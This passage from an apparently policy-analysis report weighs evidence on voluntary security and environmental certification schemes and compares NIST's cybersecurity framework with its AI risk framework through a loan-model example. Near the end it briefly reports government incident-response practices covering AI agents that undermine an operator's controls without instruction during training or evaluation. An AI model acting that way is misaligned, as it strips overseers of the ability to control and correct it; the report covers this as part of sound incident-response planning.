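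They may be wrong. Pye Tait suspected overconfidence, and its interviews include cases where the scheme clearly made a difference. One large company found 500 to 600 machines running out-of-date software because of Cyber Essentials, and its representative said nobody would otherwise have been monitoring them. A government contract requirement was the main reason 35% of users first got certified. Those organisations are less likely to have been unusually careful beforehand, so comparing their claims with those of volunteers would be a good way to estimate how much of the 92% is a selection effect.

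The comparison group also had some of the same protection. Pye Tait cites a 2023 government survey in which 20% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, far more than hold the certificate. Comparing certified and uncertified organisations may therefore understate the effect of the controls, even if it overstates the effect of the certificate.

Clark also said that organisations which require their suppliers to get certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. Of the 315 users who answered Pye Tait's question about this, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say. These answers give Clark's claim little support but don't contradict it, and she may have had other data.

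Even if certification works, it may not be worth the cost for everyone. Pye Tait estimated that certification and the necessary controls cost a firm with 10 to 49 staff £4,741 on average. The UK government's summary of economic research puts the average cost of a significant attack on a business at almost £195,000. Certification would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by about 2.4 percentage points. But that average covers businesses of all sizes. If an attack on a small firm costs a tenth as much, certification would have to lower the chance by about 24 points.

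Pye Tait concluded that the scheme "clearly demonstrates value for money", but acknowledged that this was very difficult to prove in pounds. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that value for money was hard to judge when so few organisations took part. About 31,000 organisations were certified in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

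### ISO/IEC 27001 and the COSO framework

Club theory implies that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is a better guide to security than a company's claim to use the CSF. But a study by Toftegaard of Norwegian electricity-grid operators, cited by Gandal and colleagues, found that certification had mixed effects on the operators' technical security.

They also cite Malliouris and Simpson, who studied share price movements when companies became compliant with ISO/IEC 27001. Abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain, were negative. Investors may have thought the work would cost more than it was worth, or they may have taken the news as a sign of a security problem. Neither reaction is much evidence about breaches, but the negative returns weaken the idea that outsiders reward certification.

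Pye Tait found that, of 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of its five technical controls. The sample is small, and an organisation may have good reasons for leaving a control out. But customers can't assume from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that the holder installs security updates promptly.

Evidence on the COSO framework comes from accounting. COSO is a group of American accounting and finance associations, and most US listed companies use its framework to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep their financial reports accurate. The framework is voluntary, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess these controls using a recognised framework.

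Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying. The economist Peter Iliev used that cut-off to compare companies that had to comply with similar companies that did not. The requirement led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, but it also raised their audit costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms.

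This design is better than that of most of the cybersecurity studies because a rule decided which companies had to act. Companies close to the line should be much alike, provided they didn't stay small to avoid the rule. The result concerns accounts and a legal duty, so it is not evidence about voluntary use of a security framework. But regulators could use the same method in cybersecurity whenever a requirement starts at a fixed contract value or number of employees.

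### What a convincing test would involve

None of these studies assigned organisations to a scheme at random, as economists have done with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Cyber Essentials would be a good candidate for such a trial. The government could offer free certification and technical help to small firms, hold a lottery among those that applied, and compare winners with losers a year later. Because all the firms would have wanted the help and chance would pick the winners, careful firms would be spread roughly evenly between the groups. The US Environmental Protection Agency had no such comparison group when it tracked improvements at water utilities that had volunteered for assessments.

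If 20% of small firms handle an incident each year, as in the Israeli survey, and certification lowers that to 15%, a trial with about 900 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, Britain issued more than 38,000 basic certificates in the year to June 2025. Certifying 900 small firms would cost about £4.3 million at Pye Tait's average for firms of that size. Detecting an effect anywhere near 92% would take far fewer firms.

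None of the studies described here covers the AI RMF, so they can't show whether its users have fewer AI failures. A study of that question would have the same selection effects, and the failures would be harder to count. A company usually finds out when ransomware locks its files, but a lender whose model wrongly turns down good applicants may never find out. Under the framework's Measure function, organisations are supposed to look for such errors. A company that starts looking will probably report more AI failures in its first year than one that never looks, so researchers would have to test both companies' systems rather than rely on their reports.

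## Results from voluntary programmes in environmental and chemical regulation

Researchers who study security frameworks mostly have to ask companies what attacks they suffered, but American researchers who study pollution can use public records. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports from factories on their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals in a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Chemical companies began their main programme in 1989, so researchers can track both members and non-members for a decade or more.

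The factories estimate their own releases, so the inventory is independent of the voluntary programmes but not of the companies. Companies can less easily skew regulators' decisions about which factories broke the law, or readings by technicians they did not choose.

### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. Every member had to adopt it.

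The codes listed more than 100 management practices but, like the CSF, did not require specific results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply with a small reduction, such as using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

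In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm counted as improving if its score fell.

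Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than others of their size and type. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself over time, to remove fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

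The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about two for members. Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms outside it, or members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

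*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the selection effect, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Like the study of the Israeli security survey, it used instrumental variables, one of which came from the firm's other plants. For example, if local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is likely to come from membership.

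One study found that membership in a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to more than three years of that decline.

That estimate is less firm than it looks. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee in a sample of 2,735 plants, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that Dow's engineers, for example, do not apply in Louisiana what they learn in New Jersey, although the researchers' statistical tests gave no sign of a problem. Both versions rule out a large reduction in pollution, but only the published one shows that membership increased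 it.

### Accidents

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 per 100.

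Both estimates show a fall in accidents, but one is more than four times as large as the other. For a narrower group, accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, the estimated fall was 5.75 per 100 plants. That is larger than the fall for all accidents, which is possible only if other kinds of accident became more common. The evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents is reasonable, but the 69% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

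A company has more reason to prevent an explosion than to cut emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that American chemical accidents cause $3 billion to $5 billion in losses a year. Much of that is damage to the company's own equipment and harm to its workers, while neighbours breathe the emissions. If this explains the difference in results, Responsible Care helped where companies already bore much of the loss, and its codes told managers how to avoid it.

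### Responsible Care after outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that members would need a certificate from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft of a later paper, that laws by then covered 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer distinguished a company much. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to pass audits of its headquarters and a sample of its sites by the end of 2007. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress, but they did not limit its emissions.

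The rule applied to members but not to other chemical companies, so researchers could compare how emissions changed in the two groups. In the draft's simplest comparison, the result depends on whether the change is measured in pounds or proportionally. After certification began, average air emissions per plant fell from about 190,000 pounds to 120,000 among members and from 98,000 to 80,000 among non-members. Members seem to have cut about 58,000 pounds more (the rounded averages give slightly less), but a few very large plants dominate those averages. Measured proportionally, so that each plant counts equally, emissions fell by about 46% among members and 50% among non-members.

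The published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, corrected for selection, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The draft had suggested that members' emissions were roughly 10% lower than expected from the comparison by 2009 and 2010, but those were recession years, when many plants were cutting production for other reasons. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

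These results weaken a simple reading of club theory, in which outside audits are enough to stop members shirking, but they do not show that audits are useless. Auditors of a management system can confirm that a company holds meetings and sets goals, yet learn little about its emissions.

### ISO 14001 and compliance with air-pollution law

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, also concerns the management system. A facility reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibilities, writes a plan and usually hires an outside auditor to certify the result. The initial work costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

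Potoski and Prakash measured the effect of ISO 14001 certification on whether regulators found facilities in breach of air-pollution law. Inspectors list a facility as out of compliance only after warnings and several further steps, so the record does not depend on the company's opinion. Of the 3,709 American facilities in the study, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were out of compliance for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

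The published effect of about 25 days a year is adjusted for differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't. Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of certifying from factors including its compliance record in 1995 and 1996, its size, its past inspections and the education of its neighbours. Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were the most likely to certify, and those with perfect or very poor records were the least likely. The researchers then compared facilities' later compliance, using the first step to adjust for unmeasured traits that might lead a facility both to certify and to obey the law.

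The adjusted gap was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14 points, or four to 52 days a year. An effect of that size implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without ISO 14001, much more than the average facility. This is possible, since the facilities that joined had mixed records, but it means that most of the 25 days comes from the model's adjustment.

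The correction works best if at least one factor affects compliance only by affecting whether a facility joins. Potoski and Prakash chose emissions, because American air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than how much a factory may release. Heavy polluters might still face more rules and closer attention, which would violate this assumption. Potoski and Prakash reported that the result did not depend on this choice and that several other statistical models gave similar results. They lacked data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, and some of these may explain part of the result.

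Studies disagree on whether ISO 14001 certification is associated with lower emissions. As Vidovic and colleagues summarise them, King and others (2005) found that certification showed a company was working on its management system, but found no link between certification and lower emissions. Toffel (2006) found that certified facilities cut emissions more than others. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions, which fell further the longer they held the certificate, though early adopters may have been the most motivated firms.

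The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A management system makes somebody responsible for permits, deadlines and inspections, and many violations of air law come from mishandling these. Cutting emissions often takes new equipment, which certification doesn't require. This would explain how ISO 14001 could improve compliance while King found no fall in emissions, but not why Toffel found one.

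### The Gujarat experiment

All these studies have to correct for firms choosing to join. An experiment in Gujarat, India, avoided this problem through random assignment. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator, which already required certain factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

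Under the rules, the state could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity for failing to file an audit report, and it could bar dishonest auditors. But factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. For the other half, over two years, the researchers changed four things:

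1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within two weeks and at the same spot.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

The researchers also sent technicians to some factories under the old system to see how honest auditors were without the reforms. There, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. For particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

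The reforms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories under the reformed system, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot account for the change.

About six months after the last audits, a survey of every factory in the sample found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. If pollution followed a bell curve, the average reformed factory would be cleaner than about 58% of factories in the comparison group. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most. They also had the most to fear, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

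The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed factory got all of them. Non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own in the second year. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The regulator's participation from the start also helped, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes, since few researchers could assign auditors to factories without its authority.

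### Verification, penalties and measurement

The two Gujarat systems had the same law and the same penalties on paper. They differed only in the auditors' incentives.

| Programme | Who checked | What they checked | What failure could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The company itself | Progress on the codes | Expulsion, never used | Pollution no better and perhaps worse; probably fewer accidents |
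| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | The management system | Expulsion, on paper | No clear change in emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Usually an auditor the company hires | The management system | The certificate | Better legal compliance in one study; mixed results on emissions |
| Gujarat, old system | An auditor the factory hires | Pollution readings | Fines or closure | 29% of readings falsely passed |
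| Gujarat, reformed | An assigned auditor, whom technicians re-check | Pollution readings | Fines or closure | False passes down by 80%, and less pollution |

In the clearest success, someone with nothing to gain by lying measured the harm itself, and a regulator could punish violations found in the readings. Responsible Care also used outside auditors, but they checked procedures, and no penalty depended on emissions. The table cannot isolate the effect of penalties, because both groups in the Gujarat experiment faced them, but it does show that penalties achieved little when the regulator could not trust the reports.

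America's nuclear industry offers some support for penalties. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute inspected its members and twice passed its assessment of a company to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the federal regulator a "gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a case study, with no similar companies outside the scheme for comparison. The industry also had few companies, and they competed less than chemical companies did, which makes cooperation easier.

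The American 33/50 programme is a difficult case for the view that penalties are essential. The EPA asked companies to cut releases of listed chemicals and relied on them to monitor themselves. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that members' releases of those chemicals fell significantly, but later researchers, including Gamper-Rabindran and Vidovic, found that joining made no real difference. Vidovic and colleagues list published studies on both sides, so whether the programme reduced releases remains an open question, even though it ended in 1995 and left public data.

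King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. Citing a federal report, he also said that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies of certification give little reason to think that Responsible Care has done so, at least on emissions.

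### How far the comparison reaches

The environmental evidence applies best to auditors' conflicts of interest. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally picks and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Security auditors may be far more honest than Gujarat's were, so Gujarat's 29% rate of false passes may not apply to them. A scheme's owner could measure the rate by sending someone else to repeat a random fifth of the audits.

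This kind of test would suit many security safeguards. A technician can check two weeks later whether a company's servers still have the approved settings, much as Gujarat's technicians went back to the same chimney. Such checks matter because companies may overstate their own security, as MORSECORP did when it gave the Pentagon an inflated score.

A re-check of safeguards can't measure harm. When a factory halves its emissions, its neighbours breathe less of them, but closing half of a company's security gaps may not reduce breaches in proportion, because an attacker may use one of the others. No public register records breaches at every large company each year, as the Toxics Release Inventory does for emissions. King and Lenox thought that a lack of such data would make a study like theirs almost impossible in many industries.

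For AI, part of the checking could be easier. A technician could run the same thousand loan applications through a bank's model and compare the answers with those in the auditor's report, provided the bank had kept that version of the model. Deciding which answers count as failures would be harder. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings to meet a legal limit, whereas the AI RMF lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and change it, so an inspector would have no fixed limit to enforce.

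Responsible Care's different results for accidents and pollution may also recur in cybersecurity and AI. Ransomware that halts a company's work resembles an explosion at its own plant, and managers will want advice on preventing it. Stolen customer records and unfair loan refusals are closer to emissions, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Judging by the chemical industry's record, a framework without checks or penalties should do more to prevent ransomware than to prevent these other harms.

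The nuclear industry may be a closer match than the chemical industry for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. These companies are few enough to inspect one by one, and a disaster at any of them would damage the others' reputations. But they compete fiercely, unlike the nuclear companies, and no American regulator has the power over them that the nuclear regulator had when it ordered a plant to shut down.

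## The two frameworks compared clause by clause

How far an assessor could re-check an AI system, as Gujarat's technicians re-checked factories, depends on what the two NIST frameworks specify. Both list outcomes at three levels, leave the method to the user and set no passing score. In an appendix, NIST named the CSF among several frameworks that share some of the AI RMF's features, but added that managing AI risk means dealing with many other types of risk.

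| Feature | CSF 2.0 (2024) | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 6: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | 4: Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Categories | 22 | 19 |
| Subcategories | 106 | 72 |
| Subcategories under Govern | 31 | 19 |
| Profiles | Current and target, with templates from NIST | Current and target, with no set template |
| Tiers | 4 | None |
| Informative references | To SP 800-53 and other standards | None |
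| Practical advice | Short implementation examples for each subcategory | Suggested actions in the separate Playbook |

### What the AI framework took over and left out

The profile carried over almost unchanged, and NIST suggested writing some for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or fair housing.

Many of the entries on management match closely too. A company that already uses the CSF would recognise most of these:

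| Subject | CSF 2.0 | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | GV.OC-03: understand and manage them | Govern 1.1: understand, manage and document them |
| Inventory | ID.AM-02: list software, services and systems | Govern 1.6: have a way to list AI systems |
| Risk tolerance | GV.RM-02: state it and keep it up to date | Map 1.5: determine and document it |
| Suppliers | GV.SC: ten subcategories | Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3: six subcategories |
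| Monitoring | DE.CM-09: watch hardware and software for signs of trouble | Measure 2.4: watch how the AI system behaves in use |

NIST left tiers and informative references out of the AI RMF, although version 1.1 of the CSF, the current version at the time, had both. NIST gave no reason in the text for dropping the tiers. The missing references are easier to explain, because few AI standards existed then. NIST does publish "crosswalks", tables that match the AI RMF to other frameworks, but these mostly link one list of broad outcomes to another.

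The AI RMF also has much less on what to do when something goes wrong. Detect, Respond and Recover account for 32 of the CSF's 106 subcategories. Only about six of the AI RMF's 72 deal with incidents, recovery or switching a system off.

The AI RMF's largest function is Measure, which has 22 subcategories and no counterpart in the CSF. Thirteen of them form a single category covering properties such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. The CSF's subcategories usually describe a state that a network is in, such as "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated", while Measure's usually describe an activity and a record of it. Across the whole AI RMF, 38 of the 72 subcategories mention documents or documenting, compared with about eight of the CSF's 106 that mention documenting or recording anything. An organisation can therefore satisfy much of the AI RMF by accurately documenting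 a system that works badly. Auditors who certified chemical companies under Responsible Care had the same problem with emissions.

### A loan-screening system under both frameworks

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse personal loans. An intruder might log in to change the model or copy applicants' records. The model might also refuse creditworthy people from one group more often than those from another. The bank can look up the first problem in the CSF and the second in the AI RMF.

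| Step | Intruders (CSF) | Unfair refusals (AI RMF) |
|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | PR.AA-03, on authenticating users, services and hardware | Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results |
| What it leads to | Control IA-2 in SP 800-53 | Suggested actions in the Playbook and a reading list of about 30 items |
| Safeguard | Two-factor authentication on every account that can reach the model | Whatever correction the bank chooses |
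| Test | Try to sign in with only a password | Compare results between groups, using a measure the bank chooses |
| Success | Every attempt fails | The gap is within a limit the bank has set |

IA-2 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each of its users, and two of its enhancements require multi-factor authentication, one for administrators and one for ordinary staff. NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, lists the records an assessor should examine, the people to interview and the mechanisms to test. Two assessors who checked the same accounts on the same day should reach the same answer. Passing proves that the safeguard is there, but a break-in is still possible because criminals sometimes trick staff into approving a false sign-in.

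For fairness, the Playbook page NIST's *Measure* offers a long list of suggestions. The bank might identify the groups that could suffer harm, choose a general measure of fairness, develop others with the communities affected, and "define acceptable levels of difference in performance". NIST names several measures without recommending one, and they can disagree. Here are made-up results for two groups of applicants:

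| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 600 | 400 |
| Approved by the model | 600 | 450 |
| Share of those who would repay that it approved | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Share of those who would default that it approved | 60 of 400 (15%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |

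The model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, so it passes equalised odds. It fails demographic parity, which compares approval rates, because it approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. Approved borrowers in group B also default twice as often as those in group A, so a bank that wanted an approval to mean the same thing in both groups could also object. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2017 paper on the Playbook's reading list that when groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, an imperfect score cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once, so better programming can't entirely remove the conflict.

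The bank might borrow a numerical limit from American employment guidelines. Under the "four-fifths rule", which NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) quotes, regulators look for a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The model's ratio is 45 to 60, or 75%, so it would fall short by 30 approvals. But the rule concerns hiring, and NIST noted that federal appeals courts disagree about whether someone alleging discrimination must show that a gap is large in practice as well as statistically significant. Lowering the cut-off score for group B alone could create a different legal problem. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST warned that corrections based on demographic information may conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination.

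The bank probably couldn't fill in the table anyway. It sees repayment only from the people it approves, so it never finds out how many of those it refused would have repaid. NIST's AI RMF lists the general problem, which is that the "ground truth" may not exist or be available, among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. American lenders also aren't allowed to ask most applicants for personal loans about their race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses.

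Measure 2.11 does not stop the bank from running several tests and reporting only the one it passes. A conscientious bank could make the test a real one by choosing its measure and limit in advance and having an outsider check the result, but the bank would still have designed the test itself.

The two frameworks differ less overall than this pair of subcategories suggests. Measure 2.7 covers the security of an AI system, and there the bank can use the same SP 800-53 controls as before. The CSF also has vague entries. GV.RR-01, for example, makes leaders responsible for fostering a culture that is "risk-aware, ethical, and continually improving", which a technician cannot quickly test.

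### Five supports and their state in AI

The CSF could rely on tested controls, agreed measures, shared data about incidents and vulnerabilities, a trained profession, and adopters who often bear much of the harm themselves. None of these was complete in cybersecurity. How far each exists in AI depends a good deal on whether the concern is an attack on the system or the system's own behaviour.

Security teams have used two-factor authentication, backups and software updates for years against people trying to defeat them. These controls protect the computers that run AI models as well as they protect any others. NIST is also adapting controls to threats specific to AI through "overlays" for SP 800-53, which adjust existing controls to a particular technology. Its researcher Martin Stanley described the overlays in January 2026 in an interview for GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for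 Federal AI Standards*.

Safeguards on what a model does are less settled. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. NIST presented the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI defences continuously. If that is right, a developer can't assume a safeguard still works just because it passed a test last year. Ordinary security controls need updating too, but a bank that requires two-factor authentication can expect that requirement to stay useful for a long time.

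Agreed measures were the CSF's weakest support, because NIST never settled how to measure an organisation's security overall. What the field did have was agreement on how to tell whether a given control was in place. The AI RMF's section on measurement is unusually frank about how much is missing. NIST described these difficulties, among others:

- A developer and the company that uses its system may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods.
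- Results from a laboratory may differ from what happens in real use, and a risk can be hidden early on and grow as the system changes.
- Some systems are too opaque for anyone to see why they produce a result.
- A fair comparison needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish because AI systems do tasks differently from people.
- People can game or oversimplify a measure.

The model would be an improvement if the bank's loan officers were treating group B worse than it does, but the bank can only know this if it examined their decisions, the human baseline, before replacing the officers.

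NIST was still building measures in 2026. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so this should remove one way of gaming a test. On its AI programme page, NIST also invited comments until 6 October on the TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). These projects should help people compare general-purpose models, but they will help the bank less, because the fairness of its model depends on who applies and how the bank sets the cut-off.

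Shared data has let cybersecurity teams build on each other's findings. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, it normally gets a public identifier and an entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, so any bank can check whether it runs that program. Banks have no similar way to look up unfair loan models found at other banks. Many of the failures would be specific to one lender's data, but others would be shared, particularly if several lenders bought the same product.

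NIST has begun to borrow from cybersecurity to handle AI incidents. After its May 2026 workshop, it planned to revise SP 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In its workshop report, NIST warned that response plans written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants worried that automated attacks and failing agents could move faster than human responders.

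That autumn NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released ten voluntary practices for AI developers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the practices cover agents that undermine an operator's controls without instruction during training or evaluation. They don't apply to a model that wrongly refuses loans. The agencies drew on SP 800-61 and CSF 2.0, and grouped the practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices include notifying the government, so officials may begin to see patterns across companies.

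In 2011, American regulators issued guidance that led large banks to employ staff who test models independently of the people who build them. The Playbook's reading list cites that guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank could apply this principle to its loan model immediately.

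But the regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank replaced its statistical model with an agent that reads applications and decides, the part of the guidance written for models would no longer apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out the remaining concerns for themselves. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by CRA, a consultancy that advises banks.

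Outside banking the shortage is probably worse, judging by the knowledge gaps reported in Stanford's AI Index. The AI RMF also calls for a wider range of skills than a security team normally has. Someone in the bank's IT department can switch on two-factor authentication, but to follow the Playbook on Measure 2.11, the bank would need statisticians, lawyers, specialists in how staff interpret the model's output, and people from the affected communities.

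The last support is an adopter's own stake in avoiding harm. A bank has a strong stake in preventing ransomware but a weak one in preventing unfair loan refusals, which cost it only some interest on loans that would have been repaid. The 2026 bank guidance reflects the lender's point of view. In it, the Federal Reserve and its partners defined model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and gave examples such as financial loss and errors in a bank's accounts. They also stated that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but still can for unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

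Some AI failures do hurt the adopter. An agent that pays the wrong supplier costs its owner money, and lawsuits can shift other losses back to the company responsible. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a base that must have been small, since few people used such systems in 2021. This growth gives companies more reason to be careful with generative AI. It is little evidence of similar pressure over loan models, whose victims rarely know that they have a claim.

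NAIAC, a federal advisory committee, argued in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) that agencies enforcing civil-rights laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, needed the technical capacity to investigate algorithmic discrimination. An agency with that capacity could make unfair loan refusals costly to the bank. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, the kind of discrimination a loan model is most likely to produce.

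### The case for carrying the method over

*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early argument for applying cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. It compared three ways of organising safety work: by function (as the CSF does), by stage of a model's development, and by the techniques attackers use. It recommended starting with functions, because the AI RMF already existed, and building a detailed model of the development stages and a database of attack techniques for later use.

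Events have partly followed that order, whether or not the paper influenced anyone. NIST arranged the actions in its 2024 Generative AI Profile under the AI RMF's four functions. The practices on runaway agents then applied the CSF's functions of detecting, responding and recovering to the training and evaluation stages. NIST has been putting back much of what the AI RMF left out. This is the best evidence that cybersecurity's method can transfer, but it comes from a problem that closely resembles a security incident, in which something breaks through a control and people have to contain it.

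Supporters also value a common language. NIST took several of the AI RMF's definitions, such as those of validity and reliability, from international standards, so a bank and its foreign supplier can start with the same terms. Two banks could still both report that they "evaluated fairness" after running tests that contradict each other. Supporters can reply that a customer can at least tell from a shared heading what to ask next, though that question usually has a standard answer in cybersecurity and less often has one in AI.

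A flexible framework can cover very different systems. NIST gives the example of a model that improves video compression, which may need no human oversight, while other systems do need it. A fixed list of requirements would either create unnecessary work for the first kind or require too little of the second. But flexibility also lets a careless bank choose easy tests. Regulators or customers can limit this by making some of the choices themselves for a single use, such as consumer lending, where they can be more specific than NIST.

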